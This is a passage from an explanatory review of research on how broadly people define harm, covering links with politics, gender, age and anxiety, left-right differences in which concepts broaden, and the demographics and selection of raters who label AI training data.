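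The evidence for a link with vulnerability is more consistent. Negative emotionality, the tendency to feel anxious, sad or irritable, correlated at 0.20 with concept breadth among the students. In Pratt and colleagues' survey, the 207 people with moderate or severe symptoms of anxiety scored 5.5 points higher on the 100-point Words Can Harm Scale than the other respondents, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. In one of Tse and Haslam's samples, people who had experienced psychological problems set a lower threshold for calling something a mental disorder (a correlation of 0.27). Haslam told the New Statesman (2022) that a link with anxiety makes sense "because you're more sensitive to threats".

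Pratt and colleagues discuss other possible reasons why poor mental health and a belief that words can harm go together. People who have suffered verbal abuse may have learned from it that words do damage, or the belief may make people more easily upset. These effects could reinforce each other, and a survey taken at one time can't separate them. The direction of causation matters less for predicting ratings, since an anxious rater will tend to have somewhat broader concepts whichever came first.

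### Gender and ethnicity

Women had broader concepts than men in both of McGrath and Haslam's surveys. Among the American workers, women averaged 4.22 and men 4.04, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. Among the students, women averaged 4.31 and men 4.04, a gap of nearly 0.6 standard deviations. The researchers hadn't predicted this, but it fits the results for empathy and harm-based morality, since women tend to score higher on both. On the Words Can Harm Scale, the correlation of 0.19 with gender corresponds to a gap of about 8 points out of 100.

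Tse and Haslam, however, found no significant gender difference in how broadly people define mental disorder, on either their vertical or their horizontal scale, in either of two samples. The gender gap on the HCBS may therefore come mainly from bullying, prejudice and trauma, although McGrath and Haslam don't report gender differences for each concept separately.

Results for ethnicity depend heavily on how researchers group people. Pratt and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.10) between being non-White and believing that words can harm. But the 122 Black participants scored 11 points higher than White participants, more than half a standard deviation, and 10 points higher than Asian participants. White and Asian participants therefore differed by only about a point, and combining everyone who isn't White into one category hid most of the difference. The researchers suggest that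 groups who face more verbal abuse may form stronger beliefs about its effects.

The same problem affects Tse and Haslam's finding that White and non-White Americans had equally broad concepts of mental disorder. Haslam and colleagues describe a study in which Asian Americans had narrower concepts of mental disorder than White Americans. If another non-White group had broader ones, the differences could cancel out in the average for non-White Americans.

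Country of birth made a larger difference in an Australian survey. For *Testing the diagnostic expansion hypothesis with a population-based survey*, Reavley, Jorm and colleagues (2025) gave each of 6,142 people one of five descriptions of a person called Sam and asked what, if anything, was wrong. In one version, Sam had some symptoms of depression but too few for a diagnosis. The odds of calling this depression were about a third as high for people born in non-English-speaking countries as for people born in Australia. People born in non-English-speaking countries were also less likely to use the word for the two versions in which Sam clearly met the criteria, so the difference may reflect familiarity with the term or other ways of describing distress, as well as a narrower concept.

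### Age

McGrath and Haslam found no significant correlation between age and the breadth of people's concepts (−0.10), and education was unrelated to breadth (−0.02). They had predicted that older people would have narrower concepts. If the concepts have widened over the past fifty years, people who learned them earlier may have kept the older meanings. McGrath and Haslam had also predicted that more educated people would have broader concepts, partly because of claims that college students have become unusually fragile.

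In 2021, Haslam and colleagues wrote that the early studies showed no association between age and how broadly people define harm, "contrary to the narrative of hypersensitivity among young people". A year later, the New Statesman reported from its interview with Haslam that age was not a strong predictor.

But Pratt and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.10, and in their larger sample it was significant. A true correlation of −0.10 would reach significance only about 40 percent of the time with 301 people, but nearly always with 956. The HCBS survey was too small to distinguish a weak age effect from none. Some of that weak effect also overlaps with politics, because the younger workers were slightly more liberal. Among people with the same politics, the correlation falls to about −0.06.

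Later samples mostly show the same pattern. In the first of Tse and Haslam's two samples, age had no relationship with vertical breadth (−0.004) and a borderline one with horizontal breadth (−0.11). In the second, both correlations were significant, at −0.15 and −0.19. Haslam and Tse then reported, from a survey of 474 Americans, that young adults were among the groups most likely to have broad concepts of mental illness. The Conversation's *Do you have a mental illness?* describes that survey as nationally representative.

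The Australian survey is the strongest test because the survey company had recruited its panel by random sampling from the whole population. This also addresses McGrath and Haslam's concern about their own sample, that a 65-year-old who does paid tasks online may not be typical of people that age. Reavley and colleagues compared people aged 16 to 34 with people aged 65 and over, adjusting for gender, education and country of birth.

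| Description of Sam | Share of all respondents who said "depression" | Odds for ages 16–34 relative to 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Well, with a family history of depression | 20% | 1.54 (not significant) |
| Well, with a past depression | 31% | 1.77 |
| Some symptoms, below the diagnostic threshold | 48% | 1.85 |
| Major depression | 69% | 2.19 |
| Major depression with suicidal thoughts | 77% | 1.32 (not significant) |

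An odds ratio of 1.85 means, for example, that if 40 percent of the older group called Sam's few symptoms depression, about 55 percent of the younger group would. The ratio was largest for a version of Sam who does have major depression, so younger people weren't just mislabeling healthy people. A broader concept should produce this pattern, since a lower threshold catches more real cases as well as more false ones.

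The Australian result is about the same size as a correlation of −0.10, although it looks much larger. Its odds ratio of 1.85 corresponds to roughly a third of a standard deviation between groups whose average ages are nearly fifty years apart. In Pratt and colleagues' sample, a correlation of −0.10 predicts a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations over fifty years. A small age effect therefore seems real, at least for concepts of mental illness and beliefs about harmful words. The evidence is thinner for bullying, prejudice and trauma. Sherwood found that the older group was more supportive of expanding harm-related concepts, although supporting a wider definition isn't quite the same as applying one.

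None of these surveys shows why the young differ from the old. Pratt and colleagues point out that today's young people may keep their beliefs as they age or lose them, as every generation does. Cultural change may also have affected people of all ages. McGrath and Haslam suggest that people may update their concepts throughout their lives as norms change. A weak correlation with age is therefore compatible with a great deal of concept creep.

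### How much the traits explain together

Politics, morality, empathy and gender are correlated with one another, so their separate correlations with breadth can't be added together. McGrath and Haslam used multiple regression to estimate how much each trait contributes when the others are held constant. The standardized coefficient, β, is the number of standard deviations by which breadth differs when the trait differs by one standard deviation. R² is the share of the variation in breadth that the traits together account for.

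| Trait | β, American workers (R² = 0.34) | β, Australian students (R² = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-based morality | 0.25 | – |
| Liberal politics | 0.24 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Broad harmless categories | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| Fairness-based morality | 0.13 (not significant) | – |
| Sensitivity to witnessing injustice | 0.11 (not significant) | – |
| Discomfort at benefiting from injustice | 0.02 (not significant) | – |
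| Being female | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Empathic concern | – | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Negative emotionality | – | 0.12 |
| Agreeableness | – | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Fantasy | – | 0.01 (not significant) |

Among the Americans, harm-based morality and politics account for most of the variation in breadth that the measured traits explain. Based on the correlations in the paper, morality alone accounts for about 19 percent of the variation, adding politics raises this to about 26 percent, and the other five traits bring it to 34 percent. Liberals have broader concepts even than conservatives who give harm the same weight, so politics doesn't just reflect how much people care about harm. Fairness correlated with breadth at 0.38 but explains little additional variation, because people who value fairness usually value avoiding harm too.

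Among the students, politics, agreeableness and empathic concern were no longer significant, which McGrath and Haslam attribute to overlap between them. These traits may still matter. The coefficient for empathic concern is as large as the one for negative emotionality, which did reach significance, and the confidence interval for politics runs from just below zero to about 0.19. The survey probably couldn't separate the small effects of several related traits. Being female remained significant in both samples, but adding the other traits to the model reduced the gap between men and women by about a third in each.

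The two surveys used different predictors, so their R² values don't show that the Americans' concepts were three times as predictable. The students did not answer questions about harm-based morality, the best predictor in the American survey, and the Americans did not answer questions about empathy and personality.

Even the American model leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. Measurement error accounts for perhaps a tenth of the total, so more than half is real differences between people that these traits don't capture. Pratt told The College Fix something similar about his own survey in *Belief that words cause lasting harm is tied to politics*: "The groups overlap considerably." Politics, gender and age are the traits an AI developer could most easily ask raters about, and together they probably account for no more than a fifth of the variation among the American workers.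 A developer who recruited a balance of raters on those three traits would still have little control over how broad any one rater's concepts were.

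## Which concepts are broader on the left and which on the right

The link between liberalism and the HCBS has two possible explanations. Liberals may have broader concepts of harm in general, or people on each side may have broader concepts of whatever they care about. In the second case, a scale about conservatives' concerns would correlate with conservatism instead. A pool of liberal raters should flag more content of every kind than a conservative pool under the first explanation, but more of some kinds and less of others under the second.

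The idea that liberals have broader concepts in general is part of a wider debate about the claim that liberals and conservatives differ significantly in their psychology, which *A critical evaluation and research agenda* calls the ideological asymmetry hypothesis. McGrath and Haslam based their prediction on one such difference, liberals' stronger moral focus on harm. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt offers a more political explanation in a passage reproduced in NYU Stern's *Professor Jonathan Haidt's research on "concept creep" is highlighted*, arguing that left-leaning academics will shift their concepts in ways that help them condemn conservatives. Even if he is right about academics, this would give ordinary liberals broader concepts only if they adopted the academics' definitions.

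The rival view is that people on the left and right broaden concepts to a similar degree. One argument for it concerns moral grandstanding, or making moral claims to impress others, sometimes by finding moral problems where there are none. Earlier research linked grandstanding to how strongly people hold their political views, not to which side they are on, so it could lead people on both sides to broaden their concepts.

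### A survey with concepts from both sides

Craig Harper, Harry Purser and Thom Baguley tested the two hypotheses in *Do Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right?* They surveyed 592 people in the UK in 2017 and 621 in the US in 2021. The liberal categories were prejudice, bullying and trauma, and the conservative ones were sexual deviance, terrorism and personal responsibility. Each category had four sub-areas with five examples each, making 120 examples. They included an office manager calling the break around 25 December "the Christmas holiday", as a possible case of religious discrimination, and protesters occupying a national museum and forcing it to close for the day, as a possible case of terrorism. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how well each example represented its category.

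The researchers measured political conviction by how strongly people agreed or disagreed with eight forceful statements, such as "It is ridiculous that some people support increased welfare spending". Conviction had no main effect in either country, meaning that conservatives and liberals gave about equally high ratings across all six categories combined. But conviction interacted strongly with the type of category (10.68 in the UK and 18.60 in the US).

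The interaction is roughly the difference between the slopes for the liberal and conservative categories. In the US, each one-point step toward conservatism went with ratings 9.3 points lower in the liberal categories and 9.5 points higher in the conservative ones. The British slopes were about half as steep, at −5.3 and 4.1. The standard deviation on the political scale was only 0.71 in the British sample, so two British people one standard deviation apart would be expected to differ by only three or four points out of 100 on either type of category. The paper gives the same standard deviation for the Americans, apparently by mistake, so the American slopes can't be converted this way.

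The next table shows, for each category, the gap between the median ratings of self-described liberals and conservatives, averaged across its four sub-areas. A positive number means that liberals gave higher ratings.

| Category | Average gap, UK | Average gap, US | Sub-area with the widest US gap | US medians (liberals, conservatives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice | 7 | 31 | Homophobia | 74, 32 |
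| Bullying | 5 | 10 | Exclusion | 69, 56 |
| Trauma | −1 | 1 | Being a victim | 92, 87 |
| Sexual deviance | −11 | −22 | Non-heterosexuality | 0, 59 |
| Terrorism | 0 | −10 | Activism | 30, 61 |
| Responsibility | −6 | −15 | Economic groups | 44, 64 |

American liberals and conservatives differed far more over prejudice than over bullying. The widest gap was over whether non-heterosexuality is a form of sexual deviance. The middle half of liberals gave ratings within about 5 points of one another, nearly all close to zero, while the ratings of the middle half of conservatives spanned 78 points. Conservative raters would therefore disagree with one another about this material almost as much as they would with liberal raters.

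Trauma is the clearest exception to the symmetry hypothesis. Liberals had broader concepts of first-hand trauma, such as being abused or seeing someone viciously beaten. They did not have broader concepts of indirect exposure, such as reading about a case of sexual abuse, or of common bad experiences, such as dropping a phone and breaking its screen. In the UK, the median rating for common bad experiences was 35 among liberals and 48 among conservatives, contrary to the stereotype that liberals call every setback a trauma. Harper and colleagues suggest that liberals put particular value on lived experience, which doesn't include hearing about someone else's ordeal, but they thought of this explanation only after seeing the results.

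Terrorism fits the symmetry hypothesis only partly. More conservative participants had broader concepts of terrorism when the examples involved activism. There was no clear effect for leaking or stealing data, and more liberal participants gave higher ratings to political violence and attacks such as bombing an army base. More liberal participants also had broader concepts of sexual deviance when the examples involved interest in illegal acts. Only responsibility tended to be broader among more conservative participants in all four of its sub-areas.

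### Why the American evidence is stronger

British conservatives may tend to answer near the middle of the scale, which could explain much of the British pattern. Their median was closer to 50 than the liberal median in 18 of the 24 sub-areas. People who avoid the ends of a scale rate clear cases lower and doubtful cases higher than other people do. Most examples in the liberal categories were fairly clear cases, so conservatives with this habit would seem to define those concepts narrowly. They would seem to define deviance broadly, because most people considered gay sex and common sexual practices doubtful cases of it.

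A habit of avoiding the ends of the scale would also explain several of the British exceptions. Conservatives there gave lower ratings than liberals to political violence, which nearly everyone considered terrorism, and higher ratings to everyday misfortunes, which most people did not consider trauma. Harper and colleagues' statistical model adjusts for some people giving higher ratings overall, but not for how much of the scale each person uses.

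This explanation doesn't work for the main American results. In eight of the 24 sub-areas, including homophobia, activism and non-heterosexuality, the typical liberal and the typical conservative were on opposite sides of 50. Avoiding the ends of the scale can bring a rating closer to 50 but can't move it past 50. The American results are therefore the better evidence that each side has broader concepts of some things, although recruitment probably made the contrast sharper. The researchers advertised one survey to liberals and another to conservatives, so the sample contained only 61 moderates.

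The wider gaps in the American sample don't show that the left's and right's concepts had moved apart since 2017, because the two surveys also differed in country and in the companies used to recruit participants. Each survey took place only once, so neither can show a change in any concept. The researchers acknowledge this and say their results are about breadth, although the paper's title includes the word "creep".

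### Which concepts belong on the list

Terrorism is the only one of the three conservative categories that is clearly a harm concept. For responsibility, the researchers changed the question and asked how responsible people are for their own situation, using examples such as refugees, people who are very overweight, and rape victims who had been wearing revealing clothes. A high rating means that the respondent blames the person, and someone who blames a victim may well be less inclined to see what happened as harm done by somebody else, so a high score is a poor indicator of a broad harm concept.

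Sexual deviance is harder to classify. Several of the examples are consensual acts with no obvious victim, and calling them deviant may mean only that they break a norm. But *Moralization and harmification* (Schein and Gray, 2016) argues that immorality and harm expand together in a feedback loop, so that people come to see what they condemn as harmful. On that account, a conservative who calls gay sex deviant may also believe that it hurts someone, but the survey included no question about this.

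The choice of categories largely determines whether politics has a main effect. With three liberal and three conservative categories, the differences canceled out. Without sexual deviance and responsibility, liberals' medians on the other four categories are higher than conservatives' on average, by about 8 points among Americans and about 3 among Britons. Neither list is the correct one, because nobody has a complete inventory of harms from which to draw a fair sample.

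The results also depend on the choice of examples. Harper and Purser wrote theirs after looking at how people talk about each topic in public. McGrath and Haslam dropped examples that worked badly from the HCBS, but Harper and Purser don't report doing the same. Rating some of their examples comes close to giving a political opinion. In one, people rate how well two gay men having anal sex represents sexual deviance, and the answer probably depends more on their view of homosexuality than on how widely they draw categories. The widest gap in the survey may therefore be mostly a difference in attitudes. An AI developer would see the same disagreement in the ratings whether it came from attitudes or concept breadth, but a questionnaire about concept breadth might not predict it if it came from attitudes.

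A similar problem affects the findings about liberals. In the examples of prejudice that the paper prints, the possible victims include Black people, women, gay people and Muslims, but nobody suffers for being white, male or Christian. Liberals could have a broader concept of prejudice, or just be more ready to see these groups as victims.

### Different assumptions about victims

In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026) examine the second possibility through twelve studies of what they call assumptions of vulnerability, people's beliefs about who or what is especially easy to harm, mistreat or victimize. They start from the theory of dyadic morality, which holds that everyone judges an act by comparing it with the same mental template of someone intentionally hurting a vulnerable victim. On this account, liberals and conservatives would both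 base morality on harm but disagree about who is vulnerable.

This theory competes with the one behind McGrath and Haslam's prediction, moral foundations theory, which treats loyalty, authority and purity as separate moral concerns that matter more to conservatives. Womick and colleagues suggest that conservatives instead care about authority because they see police officers as easy to harm. If so, there is less reason to expect conservatives' concepts of harm to be narrower in general.

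Participants rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree that a target is especially vulnerable to harm, to mistreatment and to victimization. An earlier version of the paper, *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions* by Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues, gives these figures for 932 Americans. A positive correlation means conservatives saw the group as more vulnerable than liberals did.

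| Group | Targets | Average rating | Correlation with conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | Rainforest, coral reef, Earth | 4.06 | −0.36 |
| The "othered" | Undocumented immigrants, Muslims, transgender people | 3.87 | −0.47 |
| The powerful | Authorities, state troopers, corporate leaders | 2.45 | 0.29 |
| The divine | God, Jesus, the Bible | 1.78 | 0.26 |

From these numbers, someone one standard deviation more liberal than average would be expected to rate the othered at 4.3 and the powerful at 2.2. Someone equally far to the conservative side would rate them at 3.4 and 2.7. Both would see the othered as more vulnerable, but the liberal would see a gap three times as wide. A summary from the University at Buffalo (2026) therefore exaggerates the result when it states that conservatives view all of these groups as equally vulnerable.

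Conservatives also don't see much less vulnerability overall. Averaged across the four groups, a one-standard-deviation increase in conservatism lowers the expected rating by less than a tenth of a point. As in the survey by Harper and colleagues, this average depends on the choice of two groups from each side. In another of the studies, conservatives saw fetuses as more vulnerable than liberals did and animals as less vulnerable, so adding several targets of either kind would shift the average.

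Assumptions of vulnerability seem to help explain moral disagreement. In one study, 400 people judged six disputed acts, including detaining immigrants at the border for long periods and burning an American flag. The association between politics and their judgments shrank by a third or slightly more when the analysis accounted for how vulnerable people thought each target was. *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later study of eight political issues, in which vulnerability predicted people's positions on the environment and marginalized groups much better than moral foundations did.

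Thinking about someone's vulnerability can change a judgment, which is some evidence against the objection that calling immigrants vulnerable is just a way of taking their side, with politics producing the rating and not the reverse. In an experiment, 506 people read about a rich executive who refuses to give money to a homeless person. According to Dolan, people who first wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable judged the refusal less harshly, and people who wrote about the homeless person's vulnerability judged it more harshly. The writing task may have worked partly by making people feel sorry for whomever they wrote about. All the participants in these studies were American, and most were white.

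Seeing a target as vulnerable is different from having a broad concept. Two raters might both count a single mild insult as bullying, but one might flag it only when the target is an immigrant and the other only when the target is a police officer. HCBS scores can't distinguish these raters from people whose concepts differ in breadth. In Dolly's story, the possible victims are two African American men, so a liberal might call her reaction prejudice because of who the men are. Researchers could test this by changing only the victims. If liberals were still more likely than conservatives to see prejudice when Dolly clutched her purse on seeing two white men in church clothes, that would be better evidence of a broader concept. No study described here gave the same people both a breadth scale and the vulnerability questions, so it isn't known how much of the HCBS's link with liberalism comes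 from the choice of victims.

Conservatives also care about the people they see as victims, so it is misleading to treat sensitivity to harm as a liberal trait. Niemi and Young (2016) argue that people identify victims to defend against what they see as injustice, and that concern about harm therefore doesn't fit neatly with one political agenda.

### When the wording creates the gap

Liberals and conservatives may also react differently to the words in a question. American conservatives usually report better mental health than liberals do. In a survey of about 60,000 adults, very conservative people rated their mental health about 19 points higher on a 100-point scale than very liberal people did (Schaffner, Hershewe and colleagues, 2025, *Do conservatives really have better mental well-being than liberals?*). Adjusting for age, income, church attendance and many other factors reduced the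 gap to 11 points.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,000 adults. Half rated their "mental health" and the other half their "overall mood", using the same five-point scale from poor to excellent. Conservatives were almost 11 percentage points more likely than liberals to describe their mental health as very good or excellent, but no more likely to describe their mood that way.

Asking about mental health instead of mood changed conservatives' answers mainly at the top of the scale and liberals' mainly at the bottom. Among conservatives, 64 percent gave one of the top two answers for mental health, compared with 49 percent for mood. Among liberals, 26 percent called their mental health fair or poor, compared with 17 percent for mood. Some of these differences were barely statistically significant, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

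Schaffner and colleagues offer two explanations. Conservatives might really have better mental health without being in a better mood, because mood is more short-term. Or conservatives may associate the term "mental health" with weakness and overstate how well they are doing. Liberals, who hear more about mental illness, may in turn be readier to see it in themselves, which would fit Tse and Haslam's finding that liberals count more kinds of condition as disorders. The experiment can't be used to tell which explanation is right, and it concerned people's own lives, not how they label other people's behavior.

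Some political gaps may depend on the term used in the question. "Hate speech", "unsafe" and "microaggression" may have political associations, and a conservative who objects to the term might refuse to apply it to a comment they would call cruel. Developers could check this by asking similar groups of raters about the same comments in different terms. If the political gap shrank when the question used "cruel" instead of "hateful", part of the original gap would have come from the word.

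### What to expect from a liberal pool

A liberal pool of raters seems to have a broader concept of harm when the harm is prejudice or, to a lesser extent, bullying. American liberals will probably rate racist, sexist and homophobic material as more harmful than American conservatives will, particularly when the example is mild or disputed. British liberals and conservatives differ in the same direction, but much less.

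Whether liberal or conservative raters flag more content should depend on the kind of harm. Liberals can be expected to flag less when asked whether disruptive protest is terrorism or whether depictions of gay sex are deviant, and raters' labels of real content show a similar reversal. The two groups should hardly differ on trauma as a whole. Suppose a dataset contained only possible cases of prejudice and of sexual deviance. Based on the average gaps between American liberals and conservatives, the liberal raters would give higher ratings overall if more than about 40 percent of the items concerned prejudice, and the conservative raters would otherwise. The exact threshold would depend on the particular items, but changing the mix could reverse which group gives higher ratings without any rater changing their mind.

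The phrase also doesn't show that liberals set a lower threshold for harm in general, since they may be responding to who the victim is or to the name of the category. If liberal raters had a lower threshold for insults, a model trained on their ratings would learn to flag mild insults against anyone, but if they were responding to the victim, it would learn to flag mild insults against immigrants and not those against police officers.

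## Who rates AI training data

Most of the evidence about raters' politics concerns Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific, two websites where people do short tasks for money. AI companies and academic researchers have hired raters through such sites, and psychologists use them to find people for surveys.

### Workers on crowd platforms

American workers on these sites lean liberal. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (Cohen, Lempert and colleagues, 2026) set people from six recruitment services against a large national election survey from 2020. Workers from MTurk, Prolific and a service that filters MTurk workers for quality were all more liberal and more Democratic than the population. The study compared people at age 48 and adjusted for education, so the lean isn't just because the sites attract young graduates. Members of commercial survey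 panels also leaned Democratic but weren't reliably more liberal.

Those data are from 2021, but Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report newer figures from late 2024 in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. They gave the same survey to 1,099 Americans from national panels and 1,510 from Prolific, using its "representative sample" option. The Prolific group matched the census closely on age and sex and roughly on race, but differed from the national panels in other ways.

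| | National panels | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Average politics (1 = very liberal, 5 = very conservative) | 3.14 | 2.83 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 39% | 51% |
| Atheist, agnostic or no religion | 22% | 36% |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 47% | 6% |
| Had talked with an AI or robot | 29% | 64% |

A quota for political party can make a sample more representative by party but still leave it unrepresentative in other ways. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) recruited Americans on Prolific with quotas for gender, age and party. Its participants were still less likely to be Protestant than the public (31 percent against 46 percent) and more optimistic about AI.

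Samples without age quotas also tend to be young. *Evaluating Amazon Effects and the Limited Impact of COVID-19* (2025) surveyed 5,027 American Amazon customers online. Of these, 51 percent were under 35, compared with 29 percent of American adults, and about 11 percent were 55 or older, compared with 38 percent. *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024), which drew on Prolific's records about its members, had a sample with too many young people and graduates, but its gender balance matched the population's.

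These differences probably have little effect on how broadly a pool defines harm on average. The Prolific participants in Pauketat and colleagues' survey were 0.27 standard deviations more liberal than the national panels. Among American workers, the correlation between liberalism and breadth of harm concepts is 0.40. Multiplying the two gives an expected difference in breadth of 0.11 standard deviations, or about 0.06 points on the six-point HCBS. Differences in age and education should add even less, because both are at most weakly related to breadth.

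Psychologists also tested most of the breadth scales on online workers. McGrath and Haslam's second American sample leaned slightly liberal too, averaging about 3.9 on a six-point political scale with a midpoint of 3.5. Because these samples are much like the raters, their correlations are more relevant to raters than correlations from the general public would be. But for the same reason, the average HCBS scores can't show whether raters have broader concepts of harm than the public.

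### Raters in published harm datasets

A pool of raters can lean liberal even when researchers recruit for political diversity. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) screened MTurk workers in advance to ensure racial and political diversity. Of the 641 who went on to rate 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism, 59 percent were liberal and 29 percent conservative.

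*ARTICLE* (Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues, 2024) gives the party affiliations of raters for two other datasets, one of about 107,000 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and one of about 2,300 comments from YouTube. The table compares these pools with three samples of American workers recruited for other research. The samples come from *Conspiracy mentality, subclinical paranoia, and political conservatism*, which used quotas for age, sex and race; *Do you really believe that?*; and *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study of misinformation.

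| Pool or sample | People | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues, first study | 641 | 59% liberal | 29% conservative |
| Sap and colleagues, second study | 173 | 54% liberal | 30% conservative |
| Twitter, Reddit and 4chan comments | 17,280 | 43% Democrat | 28% Republican |
| YouTube comments | 726 | 34% Democrat | 36% Republican |
| *Conspiracy mentality* (Prolific, March 2022) | 300 | 59% liberal | 26% conservative |
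| *Do you really believe that?* (MTurk, July 2022) | 902 | 71% Democrat | – |
| *In Crowd Veritas* (MTurk) | 200 | 46% Democrat | 28% Republican |

The share of Democrats ranges from 34 to 71 percent across pools, so a particular pool may not have the typical make-up of its platform. The YouTube raters were almost evenly divided.

A political imbalance among raters affects ratings of some kinds of content more than it affects how broadly the raters define harm on average. In the American survey by Harper and colleagues, liberals rated examples of prejudice about 31 points higher out of 100 than conservatives did. A pool with 59 percent liberals and 29 percent conservatives should therefore rate such examples about 5 points higher on average than a pool with 44 percent of each, because liberals replace conservatives in 15 percent of the pool (0.15 × 31). The two pools would give nearly the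 same ratings for trauma, on which American liberals and conservatives hardly differed.

Some people rate more items than others, so the make-up of a pool can also differ from the make-up of its ratings. In their second study, Sap and colleagues dealt with this by giving each of 571 posts six raters: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people.

### What AI companies have disclosed

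The most detailed public descriptions of AI companies' own raters are from 2020 to 2022. OpenAI surveyed 21 of the people who compared summaries for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). About 62 percent were women, and the group was more likely to be white and American.

Two years later, OpenAI's raters were quite different. The company hired contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports on the 19 who answered a voluntary survey. Just over half described themselves as Southeast Asian, about three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90 percent had a degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 percent (four people) each, followed by American at 17 percent. The survey table includes nothing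 about politics.

The American studies of breadth provide little evidence about raters like these. None of the surveys of breadth described so far took place in the Philippines or Bangladesh, and even the Australian results differed noticeably from the American ones.

Anthropic relied mainly on Americans for its early harmlessness data. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 324 crowd workers in the US who tried to provoke models into harmful replies. Two thirds had at least a college degree, twice the share in the population, and 79 percent were white, compared with 76 percent in the census. About 50 of them produced roughly 80 percent of the attacks.

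An even smaller group made many of the comparisons for Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant. Bai and colleagues regularly sent high-priority tasks to about 30 "select" workers, roughly half from MTurk and half from Upwork. The roughly 15 MTurk workers usually made 80 to 85 percent of the group's comparisons each week, because they chose to do more work and were paid per task, which encouraged shorter conversations.

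With so few people, chance matters more than the platform's political lean. Suppose a company hires 30 workers. Fifteen make 82.5 percent of the comparisons and the other 15 make the rest, with the work divided equally within each group. If the company repeated the hiring many times, the average breadth of its raters' definitions of harm, weighted by how many comparisons each rater made, would have a standard deviation of about 0.22 (in units of the standard deviation between individual workers). That is twice the shift of 0.11 expected from Prolific's liberal lean. A company that hired a second group from the same site in the same way could easily get raters who define harm noticeably more broadly or narrowly.

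*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that all the raters for DeepMind's dialogue model Sparrow lived in the UK and spoke English as their first language. About 54 percent were women, 81 percent were white and 12 percent were 55 or older. Google had 116 people rate the safety of replies for *LaMDA* (2022), and it acknowledged that 25- to 34-year-olds were overrepresented among its crowd workers compared with its users.

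Companies have since disclosed less. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the public documentation for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. It finds that developers mostly explain what they ask raters to do, but reveal little about how they select and train raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data. Chalkidis also criticizes recent documentation for not disclosing how companies collect human feedback, which he thinks may obscure the labor behind it.

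The older tables are a poor guide to the people who rate answers today. In about two years, OpenAI's group went from mostly women and disproportionately American to half men and mostly non-American. Anthropic was still using crowd workers for such judgments in July 2026, so who these workers are may still affect its models.

### How selection shapes a pool

The makeup of a rater pool depends first on who joins the platform. In 2018, American and Indian workers made up over 80 percent of MTurk's workforce, which *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018) attributes to Amazon paying workers in other countries only in gift cards. Membership can also change suddenly. According to Cohen and colleagues, Prolific's membership became skewed after July 2021, when a blogger told an audience of mostly young women that they could make money on the site. Among American workers, women's concepts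 of harm are about 0.3 standard deviations broader than men's. If the share of women in a pool rose from 50 to 75 percent, the average breadth of its members' concepts would therefore rise by less than 0.1 standard deviations.

Quality checks then remove people who seem careless, sometimes most of a sample. Oconnel et al. (2025) screened participants for attention, time taken and consistency, and only 10 percent of 354 MTurk workers and 43 percent of 345 Prolific workers passed. If careful people had broader or narrower concepts of harm than careless ones, filters this strict could change a pool considerably.

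The evidence so far suggests that quality filters have little effect on a pool's political makeup. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, which covered about 13,000 people, found that two attention checks early in a survey improved the quality of answers without making the samples less representative. Cohen and colleagues' data allow another rough test, because one of the services they used filters MTurk's own workers for quality. The filtered workers didn't differ detectably from the unfiltered ones in politics, but they scored about a quarter of a point lower on neuroticism, which is much the same trait as negative emotionality. Since that trait correlates with the breadth of people's harm concepts at only about 0.20, filtering should narrow the pool's concepts only very slightly.

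Dutta and colleagues tested another kind of filter, in which a language model was given ten of a rater's labels and asked to predict the others. They dropped raters whose labels the model predicted badly. At their preferred setting, the filter kept about 70 percent of raters in the larger dataset, and it generally kept Democrats at the highest rate of any political group. Either Democrats labeled more consistently or the model was better at predicting their views. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the model's own biases could affect the results.

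The filter probably had a modest effect on the pool. For example, if it had kept 75 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of everyone else, the Democratic share would have risen from 43 to 46 percent.

Some developers also select raters who agree with them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers labeled a set of texts as sensitive or not and compared candidates' labels with their own, using 75 percent agreement as an approximate cutoff. They counted a text as sensitive if it could cause strong negative feelings, for instance by being toxic, sexual, violent or political.

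This test could favor either broad or narrow concepts, depending on how many of the texts the researchers consider sensitive. If the researchers flag 20 of 100 texts, a candidate who flags nothing agrees with them on 80 and passes. Another who flags the same 20 and 30 more agrees on only 70 and fails, so the test favors people who flag too little. If the researchers flag 80 texts instead, a candidate who flags everything passes, while one who flags only 50 of the 80 fails. OpenAI reports only that some of the texts were sensitive, so it is unclear which kind of concept its test favored.

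Two other parts of OpenAI's process seem more likely to have favored people with broad concepts of harm. OpenAI wanted people with a high propensity to detect sensitive content, and it asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. Someone who rarely considers speech harmful would probably have listed fewer. However, a person can recognize that a political joke is sensitive without thinking it harmful, so the process might have selected more for social awareness than for a broad concept of harm. OpenAI doesn't report how broadly the people it accepted or rejected defined harm.

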